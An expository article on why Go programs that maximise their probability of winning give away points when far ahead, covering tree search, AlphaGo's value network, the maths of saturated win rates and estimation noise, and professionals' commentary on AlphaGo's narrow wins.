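# How success-probability maximisers behave once victory looks nearly certain

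## What it means to maximise the probability of winning

Go is a board game in which two players compete for territory, and whoever has more points at the end wins. Many of the strongest Go programs choose the move with the best estimated chance of winning and ignore the size of the win. When such a program is ahead, its moves can look odd. Suppose a program playing White would win by 8.5 points if both sides played well. A move in the corner would keep the whole lead, but the program instead puts a stone inside territory it already holds. Black takes the corner, and White still wins, but by only 4.5 points.

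A program like this is a success-probability maximiser, an agent that picks the action it estimates is most likely to succeed, where success either happens or does not. The margin is the number of points by which the winner is ahead at the end. There is a long record of how Go programs of this kind play with a large lead. It is relevant to the wider question in AI safety of whether a system that has almost achieved its goal would ease off, carry on as before, or start behaving strangely.

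### Territory, komi and the half point

The players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, 19 by 19 at full size, and Black goes first. Stones never move. A player captures a connected block of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and then takes the block off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both. A large group without two such points may be lost whole, which can swing the score by dozens of points.

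A game of Go ends when both players pass or one resigns. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud explain in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* that most programs score the game with a variant of the Chinese rules, in which each side gets one point for every stone it has on the board and one for every empty point its stones surround. White also receives komi, a fixed number of points to make up for moving second. In their example on a 7 by 7 board, Black has 21 points and White has 28 plus a komi of 5.5, so White wins by 12.5.

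The half point in the komi rules out ordinary ties and means a single intersection can decide a game. If Black has 184 of the board's 361 intersections and White has 177, White wins by half a point with a komi of 7.5. If one of White's intersections went to Black instead, Black would win by 1.5 points. A resigned game has a winner but no margin, because there is no final count.

### How a program picks a move

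For decades, game programs searched through possible moves and replies and used a hand-made formula to score the resulting positions. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that generations of researchers, including Plaat, grew up with this method. It worked for chess, but nobody could write a formula for Go that was both fast and reasonably accurate.

Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, does not need an evaluation function. The program repeats four steps until its thinking time runs out. It starts from the current position and follows promising moves down a tree of positions it has already examined. When it reaches a move it has not tried, it adds the resulting position to the tree. It then plays the game out from there using a quick rule, in the simplest case choosing moves at random. Finally, it uses the result to update the average stored at every position along the path.

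Which moves count as promising depends on how well they have done and how often the program has tried them. Coulom (2007), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, a set of slides about Rémi Coulom's own Go program, gives a common rule: follow the move *i* with the highest value of

$$\frac{W_i}{N_i} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}$$

where *W* is the number of playouts won after that move, *N* the number of playouts spent on it, *t* the number spent on all the moves together, and *c* a constant. The first term favours moves with good results and the second favours moves with few trials. The slides show three moves with ten playouts each, and then the same thirty playouts shared out again with fifteen for the best move and nine and six for the others. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move that has received the most playouts, which is nearly always the one with the best average.

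This procedure doesn't specify what number a playout should return. If it returns the score, the averages are expected margins. If it returns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the average at a position is the share of playouts won from there. This is the program's win rate, its estimate of the probability of winning. Some programmers use −1 for a loss, which stretches the scale but doesn't change how the moves rank.

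A win rate is an estimate. Its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of playouts, so a precision of 0.01 takes about 10,000 playouts, according to Coulom. Averaging can also bias the estimate. Couëtoux and colleagues describe a threat to which the opponent has one good answer. The search also tries the bad answers, which all lead to big wins and raise the average. The threat then looks better than it is, so a program may play it immediately when it should have saved it for later.

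### Why programmers chose to count wins

The argument for counting wins is older than this kind of tree search. Chen (2004), in *Maximizing the chance of winning in searching Go game trees*, objected to programs that searched for the move with the most expected territory. In a tournament, Chen wrote, a win by one point is worth as much as a win by a hundred, whereas maximising expected territory would be right for a gambling match at a dollar a point. Chen's own program, Go Intellect, lost a tournament game that it had led by about 20 points. One of its important groups was not yet safe, and a defensive move would have made the win almost certain. The search instead chose a move that seemed to gain more territory, and the opponent later killed the group.

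Maximising the probability of winning and maximising the average score can lead to very different choices. In an invented example, one move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by 1.5 points, for an average score of 0.4. Another wins by 60.5 points 20% of the time and otherwise loses by 5.5, for an average of 7.7. A program that maximises average score chooses the second move and loses four games in five. A program rewarded with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss chooses the first, because its expected reward is 0.95 rather than 0.20.

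If a Go program is rewarded for its score instead of for winning, a slim chance of a huge win could outweigh a strong chance of winning by half a point. Tree search is especially prone to this mistake because it averages over so many positions. In *SAI*, a project to build a Go program that can aim for larger wins, Morandin, Amato and colleagues say this is why simply replacing the win/loss reward with the score would weaken play.

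Scores also give the wrong weight to small differences. One intersection out of 361 barely shifts an average score, though it may decide who wins. A win/loss reward changes only between a narrow loss and a narrow win. Because every winning margin earns the same reward, a program that is well ahead can play slackly.

Chen tested the idea in an experimental version of Go Intellect. It did fine when no fights were in progress, but when groups were still fighting to survive it played slightly worse than the ordinary version, because it could not estimate the chances of each fight well enough. A compromise did help: the program still maximised territory but added ten points to its evaluation when it put the chance of winning above 99%. So a program gains from maximising its chance of winning only if it can estimate that chance reasonably well. Playouts made it possible to do this with little computation,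 since the program only has to finish a game and check who won.

Go programs soon switched from valuing simulated games by their score to counting only wins and losses. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom presented an early version of Crazy Stone in which "the value of a simulation is the score of the game". In April 2006, Baeckeroot mentioned trying 1 for a win and −1 for a loss instead, in *MonteGNU. Stat questions*, a message to the mailing list of the open-source program GNU Go that mostly requested help with the statistics. MoGo, which from August 2006 ranked first among 142 programs on a server for 9 by 9 Go, used 1 and 0. Its programmers, Wang and Gelly, justify the choice in one sentence of *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, calling the win/loss result "much more robust" than the territory score.

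Under perfect play, every position is already won or lost, so its true value is either 1 or 0. A win rate of 0.7 reflects the imperfect play in a program's simulations. People usually read it as a probability of winning, which is sensible for a game between fallible players, but the program's estimate of that probability can be badly wrong.

By November 2007 Crazy Stone was also choosing moves by win rate. One of Coulom's slides on its playing style is titled "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot". Under the same reward, a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one, so a program that is behind will risk points on any long shot that might turn the game around.

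### AlphaGo and the value network

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, kept the win/loss reward but changed much else. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version, which combined tree search with two kinds of neural network.

A policy network takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move. The DeepMind team trained one on about 30 million positions from human games on a Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. AlphaGo used these probabilities to guide its search towards likely moves. The team also improved a copy of the network by self-play, in which it played earlier versions of itself and received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After each batch of games, the training made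 the moves from won games more likely and the moves from lost games less likely.

The improved copy then produced the training data for a value network, which takes a position and returns a single number estimating how the game will end. The team drew 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and labelled each +1 or −1 according to who won. Training reduced the squared difference between the network's output and the label. A position from a game won by half a point had the same label as one from a game won by fifty, so training did not reward the network for distinguishing them.

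During a game, AlphaGo evaluated each new position in its search tree with both the value network and a fast playout, giving the two results equal weight. After searching, it played the move it had visited most. An output *v* on the scale from −1 to 1 corresponds to a win probability of (1 + *v*)/2, and AlphaGo resigned when the value of its best move fell below −0.8, a 10% chance of winning. Silver and colleagues trained the value network only for a komi of 7.5. They also left out dynamic komi, an older technique that changes the komi in the program's calculations to make a lopsided game look closer. AlphaGo therefore had no component designed to protect its margin.

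AlphaGo's successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and the open-source program Leela Zero, are also built around a policy and an estimate of the probability of winning. Morandin and colleagues write that, because of this design, the programs choose inferior moves when they are ahead, often win by small margins, and cannot be set to aim for a particular margin.

### Slack moves

A slack move gives up part of the margin without changing who wins. White played one in the example at the start by placing a stone inside its own territory. Go Intellect made the opposite mistake when it went after more points and lost a game it was winning.

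In a real game, a slack move, which gives up points but keeps the win, can be hard to tell apart from a mistake that gives up the win. If a program gives away four points and goes on to win, the move may have been slack, or it may have turned a won position into a lost one that the opponent then failed to exploit. Because the program wins in both cases, telling them apart requires an exact solution of the position or, if none is available, the judgement of a much stronger player.

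Even when a move is certainly slack, its cause may not be obvious. Four explanations could account for White's stone, and more than one may hold at once. If the cause is indifference to margin, the stone and the corner move are equally likely to win and earn the same reward, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If it is deliberate avoidance of risk, the stone gives up four points to remove some small danger and make the win safer; Chen notes that human players who are ahead avoid invasions and fights for this reason. If it is estimation error, the stone makes the win no safer, but noise or bias has raised its estimated win rate slightly above that of the corner move, so the program chooses it. The cause may also be lack of urgency. A win a hundred moves from now earns the same reward as a win in ten, so the program can put off the moves that would finish the game and play moves that do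 nothing.

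## Theory: why a large lead leaves little to choose by

When a program is far ahead, almost every reasonable move has nearly the same win rate. The size of the differences depends on how the win rate changes with the lead, which a simple model describes.

### What one point is worth

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, needed a formula that gives the win rate for any number of bonus points. It has to rise as a player receives more points, and it has to stay between 0 and 1. They chose an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

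$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-bm}}$$

Here *p* is the win rate, *m* is the lead in points after komi, and *b* is the steepness, which measures how settled the game is. The same formula results if the final margin follows a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution centred on *m* with a standard deviation of about 1.8/*b* points. A steepness of 1 therefore means the final margin typically lands within about two points of the current lead.

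Morandin and colleagues put the lowest sensible steepness on a 19 by 19 board at about 0.01, because even a very weak player could not lose from the opening with a bonus of 361.5 points. The highest is about 10, at the end of a game, when the score is settled. At that steepness, a half-point lead gives a win rate of 0.993 and a half-point deficit gives 0.007.

The slope of the curve gives the approximate value of one more point:

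$$\frac{dp}{dm} = b\,p(1-p)$$

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest in an even game, where it is 0.25, and falls towards 0 as the win rate approaches 0 or 1. With *b* = 1, a program's win rate drops from 0.88 to 0.73, a loss of 0.15, when its lead falls from 2 points to 1. When its lead falls from 10 points to 9, its win rate drops by only 0.00008, nearly two thousand times less.

Saturation depends on the product of steepness and lead, so a ten-point lead is not always enough. With *b* = 0.1, such a lead gives a win rate of only 0.73, and each point is still worth about 0.02. With *b* = 10, a lead of a point and a half is already saturated. Points of lead that were worth protecting in the middle of the game can therefore become almost worthless at the end, except for the last point or so, which decides the result.

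The exact figures depend on the choice of a sigmoid. Some version of the effect would still appear with any other smooth curve that keeps rising towards 1, because such a curve must eventually flatten out.

The model fits badly when a game depends on a single fight. In *Score mean versus probability*, a discussion on a forum for Go players, one player gives the example of a position that wins by 50 points if an attack on a big group works and loses by 2 if it fails. Similarly, a player who is 20 points ahead but has a 2% chance of losing a group worth 50 points has a win rate of 0.98. Giving away five points elsewhere does not change that rate, because the player still wins if the group lives and loses if it dies. Points are worthless here even without any saturation. Only a move that protects the group helps, and Chen's Go Intellect failed to play such a move when it lost its 20-point lead.

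### The comparison with vanishing gradients

In *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays with handicap*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) compare the flat ends of the curve to the "vanishing gradient" problem in neural networks. Training adjusts each weight in a network in proportion to its gradient, which is how much a small change in that weight would change the network's error. If a signal passes through a sigmoid on its way to the output, the gradient is multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the sigmoid's output. When *p* is close to 0 or 1, this factor is tiny, and the weight barely moves even if it is badly wrong. With several such layers the factors multiply, and the product of ten is at most about one millionth.

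A flat curve affects training and move choice differently, though the mathematics is the same. Training takes smaller steps when the gradient is smaller, so a flat curve slows it down even if every number is exact. A program choosing a move only has to find the highest win rate. If its win rates were exact and the curve's steepness stayed fixed, it would always take the extra point, because 0.99995 is more than 0.99988.

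So the flat curve cannot explain slack moves by itself. Something else must outweigh the tiny difference in win probability or erase it. Rounding can erase it, because in the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, with *b* = 1, the win probability for any lead of 18 points or more rounds to exactly 1. Perfect play also erases it, since every won position then has a value of 1 whatever the margin. In most real programs, however, the most likely cause is error in the win rates.

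### How noise hides the difference

Suppose a program runs *n* playouts after each of two moves, one of which keeps a point more than the other. The difference it needs to detect is about *b p*(1 − *p*). The random error of each average has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the error of the difference between two averages is √2 times as large. Dividing the signal by the noise gives

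$$\frac{b\,p(1-p)}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}} = b\sqrt{\frac{n\,p(1-p)}{2}}$$

Both shrink as the lead grows, but the signal shrinks in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*) and the noise only in proportion to its square root. If the difference has to be at least two standard errors to be reliable, the program needs

$$n = \frac{8}{b^2\,p(1-p)}$$

playouts for each move. With *b* = 1 this gives:

| Win rate | Lead in points | Value of one point | Playouts needed per move |
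|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 800 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 8,000 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 80,000 |

The last row slightly overestimates the number of playouts needed, because the slope understates how much dropping a whole point there lowers the probability of winning. An exact calculation gives about 50,000. By either method, each further point of lead multiplies the number of playouts needed by almost three.

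A program with a large lead can tell which of two moves is better only by comparing how many playouts each one loses, and there are hardly any losses to compare. If both moves have a win rate of 0.9999 and the program runs 1,000 playouts after each, then about eight times in ten it will see no losses after either move, leaving it with two identical records of 1,000 wins.

When the averages tie in AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero, the policy network determines the choice. The search's bonus for rarely tried moves is also proportional to the probability that the policy network gives each move. The visits therefore end up roughly in proportion to those probabilities, and the program plays the move the network rates highest rather than a random one. Whether an indifferent program of this kind gave away points would depend on which moves its policy network had learned to favour in training.

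In *MCTS with Information Sharing*, a thesis about the open-source Go program Pachi, Baudiš (2011) blames a "low signal-to-noise ratio" for the poor moves that tree search makes in very lopsided positions. So many playouts are already won that a move that increases the lead scores only slightly better than one that does nothing.

### Errors that more search does not remove

More playouts reduce random error, but a value network also makes systematic errors, which can remain however long the search runs. Evaluating the same position again repeats the same error. A search averages over many positions, which cancels errors that vary from one position to the next. But if the network misjudges a group that is present in all of them, the average will be wrong in the same direction.

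Suppose a network overrates one move's win rate by 0.001. In an even game with *b* = 1, that error is equivalent to 0.004 of a point and hardly matters. With a lead of 20 points, the same error can make the program choose a move that loses 13 points, because the win rate with a 7-point lead is only 0.0009 lower. A program with errors of this size could let its lead shrink to about 7 points before the differences in win rate were large enough to reliably stop it. With *b* = 10, near the end of the game, the lead could shrink to 0.7 of a point. The program could therefore win narrowly without being cautious, because its estimates are too coarse to protect a bigger lead.

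This argument assumes that the network's errors stay constant as the win rate approaches 1, but they may not. A network usually computes its win rate by squashing an unbounded number, which plays the role of *bm*, into the range from 0 to 1. If the errors in that number stayed constant, the errors in the win rate would shrink as fast as the signal, and the network would rank moves as well at 0.9999 as at 0.5. Training does little to make the errors shrink this way. AlphaGo's value network was trained to reduce its squared error, and on a scale from 0 to 1 an error of 0.001 in a position adds only a millionth to the average. Only experiments can show how large the errors are in practice.

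### Why the best-looking move is usually overrated

Picking the highest of several uncertain estimates adds its own bias, because it favours options whose errors happen to be positive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all truly worth 0. The estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest of the three averages 0.85. With thirty such options, the highest estimate averages about 2.

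The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) replaces some of the original figures because a simulation error had made the effect look too small. When the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option is overrated by 0.54 on average and is the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

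A large lead has the opposite effect and brings the moves' win rates closer together. Suppose there are three moves, each a point apart, with 1,000 playouts for each and *b* = 1. At a win rate of 0.99, their true values are about three standard deviations apart, so the program should nearly always find the best one. At 0.999 the gap is one standard deviation. At 0.9999 it is 0.3, and the chance of finding the best move falls below half, compared with a third for random guessing. These figures are rough because playout averages this close to 1 no longer follow a normal distribution.

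A move with a true win rate of 0.9999 cannot be overrated by more than 0.0001, so the serious errors involve moves that are much worse than they look. Suppose a safe move has a win rate of 0.998, which the program estimates correctly, while another move wins only 90% of the time but is rated 0.999 because the network has misjudged a group. The program picks the second move. With a couple of hundred legal moves to compare, one error of this sort is enough, because the program always picks the move with the highest estimate.

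The usual remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and pulls noisy estimates further. This reduces the bias in the estimate for the top-ranked move. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, notes that both Smith and Winkler's paper and a closely related paper by the post's author use this method. But if all the estimates are equally noisy and start from the same expectation, the correction leaves their order unchanged, and the program plays the same move. It helps with the choice only when some moves have been tested much less than others. Most programs play the most-visited move, which is a crude protection against choosing a little-tested move with a lucky average, since the search gives such a move more playouts until its average falls.

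*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on the same problem in economics, finds that cross-fitting performs best when the options are similar. Cross-fitting uses one part of the data to choose the winner and another to measure it. In a Go program, this would help prevent an inflated reported win rate, but not much if the same inaccurate network produced both parts of the data.

### When giving up points is sensible

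A slack move can also be the right move. Suppose a program must choose between two moves, each leading to a normally distributed final margin. The first has a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 5, and the second has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The probability of winning depends on how many standard deviations the mean lies above zero, which is two for the first move and three for the second. The first therefore wins with probability 0.977 and the second with probability 0.9987. By giving up four points of average margin, the program loses between one and two games in a thousand instead of 23.

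A program that is ten points ahead should give up one point for anything that narrows the spread of outcomes by more than a tenth. In the sigmoid model, a move that settles the last fight on the board increases the curve's steepness, *b*, so the product *bm* can rise even though the lead, *m*, falls.

Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022), in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*, propose that a deterministic game such as Go behaves like a random one for a program that can only approximate it. In their account, the program's uncertainty about a position takes the place of chance, so one can still speak of a spread of outcomes. They first worked out the theory for games with real randomness and found that the best policy for winning treats uncertainty differently depending on whether the player is ahead or behind. They then tested the idea on Go software with the help of a human expert.

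Caution has diminishing returns as well. With a lead of 20 points and a standard deviation of 2, the chance of losing is less than one in 10²³. Giving up another five points to halve the standard deviation would reduce that chance further, but no search could measure the improvement. Deliberate caution is therefore a good explanation of slack moves only while there is a real risk of losing, or the program estimates that there is.

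According to Baudiš, a strong human who is ahead closes off the last weaknesses and avoids complications, whereas a tree-search program carelessly enters sequences where a mistake would be dangerous. He is a programmer describing how such programs play, and he does not count how often this happens, but the behaviour he describes fits estimation error better than caution.

### No reason to finish

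A goal that counts only success or failure gives no extra credit for finishing sooner. In *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*, Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues (2011) study automated planning problems in which a system earns a reward of 1 when it reaches its goal and 0 for everything else. The reward is undiscounted, which means it is worth the same however late it arrives, so the total expected reward equals the probability of reaching the goal.

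Their example is the shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The operator wants the plan most likely to succeed, and there is no penalty for taking extra steps. The system can therefore loop, inserting the control rods, raising them and inserting them again, without reducing its chance of success.

A smaller example shows why this causes trouble. An agent in room A can walk through a door to the goal or step into room B. From room B it can only step back into A. No action ever fails. The best achievable probability of success from a state *s* satisfies

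$$P^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,P^*(s')$$

where *T* is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. The best probability is 1 in both rooms, because the agent can always return to A and take the door. Standing in A, the agent finds that the door has a value of 1 and that stepping into B has a value of 1 too. If it picks any action with the highest value, it may walk back and forth forever. At every step it could still succeed with certainty, and it never does.

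Kolobov and colleagues call such a set of states a trap. Ordinary planning methods can get stuck in one, so their algorithm finds each trap and gives all its states the value of the trap's best exit. It then builds the plan backwards from the goal so that the actions it picks lead there.

An agent that compares whole plans would avoid the endless loop, since a plan that never reaches the goal has a success probability of 0. It would still have no preference between finishing now and finishing after a thousand detours. An agent that chooses one step at a time, as a Go program does, could loop forever unless the rules or its search prevent it. The rules of Go forbid repeated positions, so a program can delay the end of the game but not avoid it. Chess pieces can move back and forth, which gives a chess program more room to delay.

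If the agent can make mistakes, delay slightly lowers its chance of winning. With one chance in 10,000 of a fatal blunder on each move, a hundred unnecessary moves reduce the win probability by about 0.01. This gives the agent a slight reason to finish sooner, but only if its estimated win rate accounts for its own mistakes instead of assuming perfect play.

One way to create urgency is to discount later rewards, but this changes the goal. If each step multiplies the value of success by 0.999, a certain win a hundred steps from now is worth 0.905, and the agent will prefer an immediate gamble with a 95% chance of success. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) instead describes a method that first finds the plans with the highest probability of success and then picks the one with the lowest expected cost. This method never accepts a lower chance of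 success to reduce cost.

Kolobov and colleagues also show what can happen if the two goals are merged into one number. In their example, one action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and another costs 3 and always succeeds. If failure carries a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer the certain success. A large enough penalty restores the strict order, but they know of no principled way to choose that penalty in advance.

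With a limited budget, by contrast, the agent can never return to the same state if every action uses up some of the budget, so there are no loops. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) point this out in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, and add that the time limit in planning competitions has the side effect of favouring plans that reach the goal quickly.

### The same problem when far behind

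Because the sigmoid is symmetrical, a program that is losing badly gains as little from saving points as one that is winning easily. With *b* = 1, falling from 9 points behind to 10 behind lowers the probability of winning by 0.00008, the same as falling from 10 ahead to 9 ahead. The noise calculation is also the same.

When a success-probability maximiser is behind, however, it favours risk instead of avoiding it. For example, a safe line of play that loses by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, wins about once in 740 games. A wild line that loses by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, wins almost one game in six. Pasqualini and colleagues find that the best policy for winning chooses actions with a higher score variance when it is behind.

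In a coin game described in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, each head adds a point and each tail takes one away, so every strategy has an average score of zero. The best strategy is to stop flipping once the score reaches 6 and to gamble heavily when behind. A player who follows it tends to win narrowly or lose badly. Coulom's "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot" describes the same pattern, which arises in the coin game without any estimation error.

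Estimation error is nevertheless more dangerous when the program is losing. The program can overestimate a win rate near 0 by almost the whole scale, but a win rate near 1 only slightly. If every move loses, the move with the highest estimate is the one the program overrates most. Baudiš describes this in handicap games, where one side starts with extra stones. A strong human who is behind waits for the opponent to make a mistake. A tree-search program should ideally set a subtle trap, but it tends to play a move that any competent opponent can refute. The forum post *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* makes a similar argument about value networks. If the network's estimate leaves some doubt about whether a position is lost, the network may favour moves that hide the weakness over moves that would really improve the chance of winning.

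Kolobov and colleagues call a state from which success is impossible a dead end. In the version of their theory that ranks plans first by probability of success and then by cost, they treat all plans from a dead end as equally good. Go programs usually resign before reaching such a position, so some of their strangest moves never appear in game records.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations make different predictions about slack moves made by a program that is ahead.

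| Explanation | Effect of the slack move on the true chance of winning | Effect of a longer search | What should remove the slack moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference to margin | None | Little | A very small reward for margin, at no cost in wins |
| Avoidance of risk | Raises it | Fewer slack moves, as the search resolves the dangers | A larger reward for margin, at some cost in wins |
| Estimation error | None, or lowers it | Fewer if the error is random, no fewer if it is systematic | Better estimates, or a scale on which the moves differ more |
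| Lack of urgency | None, or lowers it slightly through later mistakes | Little | A small cost per move, or a deadline |

Where a program gives up points is another clue. A cautious program should give them up near groups that are still in danger and stop once those groups are safe. An indifferent one should continue after everything is settled and, if it has no particular habits, should sometimes gain points as well as lose them. A program that lacks urgency need not lose any points, and the effect shows up mainly in the length of the game.

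Indifference and estimation error are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both increase as the win rate approaches 1 and the program usually still wins in either case. A program that is only indifferent chooses among moves that really win equally often, so it should never turn a won game into a lost one. If the program is making estimation errors, some of the moves that look slack will be losing mistakes, and an opponent who knows where those errors lie should be able to provoke them.

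To test whether a slack move is safer than the move that keeps the points, an experimenter can play out many games from the position after each move and compare the results. But the experimenter, like the program, needs a large number of games to detect a small difference. Showing that a slack move raises the chance of winning from 0.999 to 0.9999 would take more than 5,000 games from each position. Positions that have been solved exactly avoid part of this problem, because a single calculation shows whether a move keeps the win.

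## Match records: how Go programs played when ahead

The idea that strong Go programs waste points when they are ahead comes largely from AlphaGo's public games of 2015 to 2017 and professionals' commentary on them. AlphaGo did give points away, but it is much harder to tell from the games why.

### How large the wins were

On 23 May 2017 AlphaGo, playing White, beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point. At the press conference, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis explained the margin by saying that "AlphaGo always tries to maximize its probability of winning", not the size of the win, and so takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk" (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017).

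DeepMind trained AlphaGo only to win, which is enough to make it indifferent to its margin of victory. Giving up points may also make the win safer, but that depends on the particular moves.

All five of AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol in March 2016 ended in resignation, four by Lee and one by AlphaGo, so none had a final counted score. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) reports that Lee was about 2.5 points behind when he resigned Game 5, with only half-point moves left. It also reports that he was more than 10 points behind at the end of Game 2, so not all of AlphaGo's wins were narrow.

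*AlphaGo*, a web page that lists the program's public games, gives these results:

| Games | Played | Ended with a count | Winning margins in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, October 2015 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 5 | 0 | none |
| Online games, around New Year 2017 | 60 | 14 | 0.5 to 7.5 |
| Ke Jie, May 2017 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AlphaGo against itself, 2016 and 2017 | 58 | 3 | 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 |

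AlphaGo played 60 online games against professionals, mostly under the name Master, and won them all. In the 14 games played to the end and counted, its median winning margin was 2.5 points, and it won only two by half a point.

These margins are weak evidence of slack play. Players who are far behind usually resign, so the games that reach a count tend to be close, and a program that never wasted a point could leave a similar record. Games between equal opponents can also be close without either side playing slackly. Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, 9 dan, found that in one game AlphaGo played against itself, the correct lines of play led to a half-point difference, even through a final fight over a huge group (American Go E-Journal, *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 4*).

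### Points lost in the endgame

Redmond's commentaries are better evidence, because he looked at how the lead changed during a game. He admired how Master simplified complicated positions. But the American Go E-Journal's *Redmond's AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017) reports that he also described a "disturbing habit of losing several points in the endgame" and then winning by the smallest possible margin. Only two of the 14 counted games ended with that margin, though Master may have wasted points in games it won by more.

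One of the clearest cases came a few days after the first Ke Jie game, when five professionals played as a team against AlphaGo. Near the end, they tried a tricky move that might have gained them a point or two. According to *AlphaGo*, the program's reply gave them much more, but it was so far ahead that this made no difference, and the team resigned.

After the Ke Jie match, DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and Redmond reviewed many of them on video. According to one viewer, Redmond often found the winning side ahead by 1.5 or 2.5 points about 20 moves before the end, and careless moves then cut the lead to 0.5 but never lost the game. Redmond said this happened because AlphaGo aims to win and the win was already certain. By 2020 he expected the pattern. The American Go E-Journal's *Redmond Reviews* (2020) records that he announced his commentary on Game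 44 by promising "a half point difference of course".

Caution is a poor explanation of these late moves. In the sigmoid model with a steepness of 10, which suits a nearly finished game, cutting a lead from 2.5 points to 1.5 lowers the win rate by about three in ten million, while cutting it from 1.5 to 0.5 lowers it by 0.7 percentage points. A cautious program might give up the first point, but it should give up the second only if doing so reduced the risk of losing. In the viewer's opinion, the lost points had not reduced that risk.

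The remaining explanations are indifference and estimation error. If the search had followed every important line to the end of the game, both moves were certain wins, so AlphaGo's objective did not favour either. If it had not, AlphaGo's estimates would have to be off by nearly a percentage point to hide the difference between the moves. Errors of that size should occasionally turn a half-point win into a loss. The viewer's account includes no such losses, which favours indifference.

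However, self-play is a lenient test because the opponent uses the same networks and will tend to miss the same weaknesses. The losing side also gains nothing by losing narrowly, so its slack moves should sometimes make the lead grow. Without a count of how often leads grew and shrank, it is hard to say how strong the pattern is.

The final margins are also uncertain, because all 50 games ended in resignation and a score requires playing out the remaining moves. In a 2017 forum thread, *AlphaGo vs. AlphaGo*, a reader did this for Game 20, which Black had officially won, and got a half-point win for White. A strong amateur first got a 1.5-point win for White, then noticed he had missed a problem in the middle of the board and revised this to a half-point win for Black. If a strong amateur can be off by two points in a game that is almost over, a reported loss of one or two points needs careful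 checking.

### Where caution is more plausible

In some games AlphaGo's lead was still at risk, so playing safely made more sense. DeepMind later published a commentary on the Lee Sedol match that includes some of the win rates AlphaGo calculated during play. In *Game 5*, Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016) give AlphaGo's win rate as 84% after move 90 and 86% after move 106. Between those moves, AlphaGo let Lee reduce its territory in the centre and answered with a solid move, which Fan, Gu and Zhou take as a sign that AlphaGo was very optimistic.

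By move 144 AlphaGo's win rate was 92%. If AlphaGo was then ahead by about 2.5 points, as it was when Lee resigned, the sigmoid model gives a steepness of about 1, and losing a point would have lowered its win rate by about 11 percentage points. At that stage, giving up points still made sense only if AlphaGo gained something in return.

The Ke Jie game may be a similar case. In *AlphaGo vs Ke Jie Game discussion*, the forum member Uberdude thought that AlphaGo had been further ahead than its half-point win suggests and had played a "soft/safe endgame". Redmond's analysis also had it leading from fairly early on, according to the American Go E-Journal. But playing softly doesn't necessarily make a win safer, and neither account identifies a danger that AlphaGo removed.

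White's play in Game 10 of the self-play series looks incautious. At move 113, Redmond thought White was ahead and the game was ready for a peaceful endgame. By move 121, White had given up about 20 points, and a battle involving ten groups followed, but White still won the game. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 10 (Part 2)* (2017) describes the exchange as an unexpected trade, so White got something in return and may not have played slackly.

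These games show little sign of having been affected by a lack of urgency. Irpan (2016), in a blog post during the Lee Sedol match, pointed out that the objective of this kind of game program includes neither the margin of victory nor the time used. Yet Redmond credited Master with bringing games to an early end, whereas some chess programs put off checkmate for many moves. Strong opponents often resign lost games of Go, which leaves a program little chance to prolong them.

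### Yudkowsky's reading

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) after Game 2 and published it that March as AlphaGo was winning Game 3. He argued that AlphaGo "doesn't care how many points it wins by", so its lead need not show up as extra territory. The board could look balanced to human experts while Lee's chances steadily shrank. Commentators who thought a game had swung late towards AlphaGo might have failed to see that it was ahead all along.

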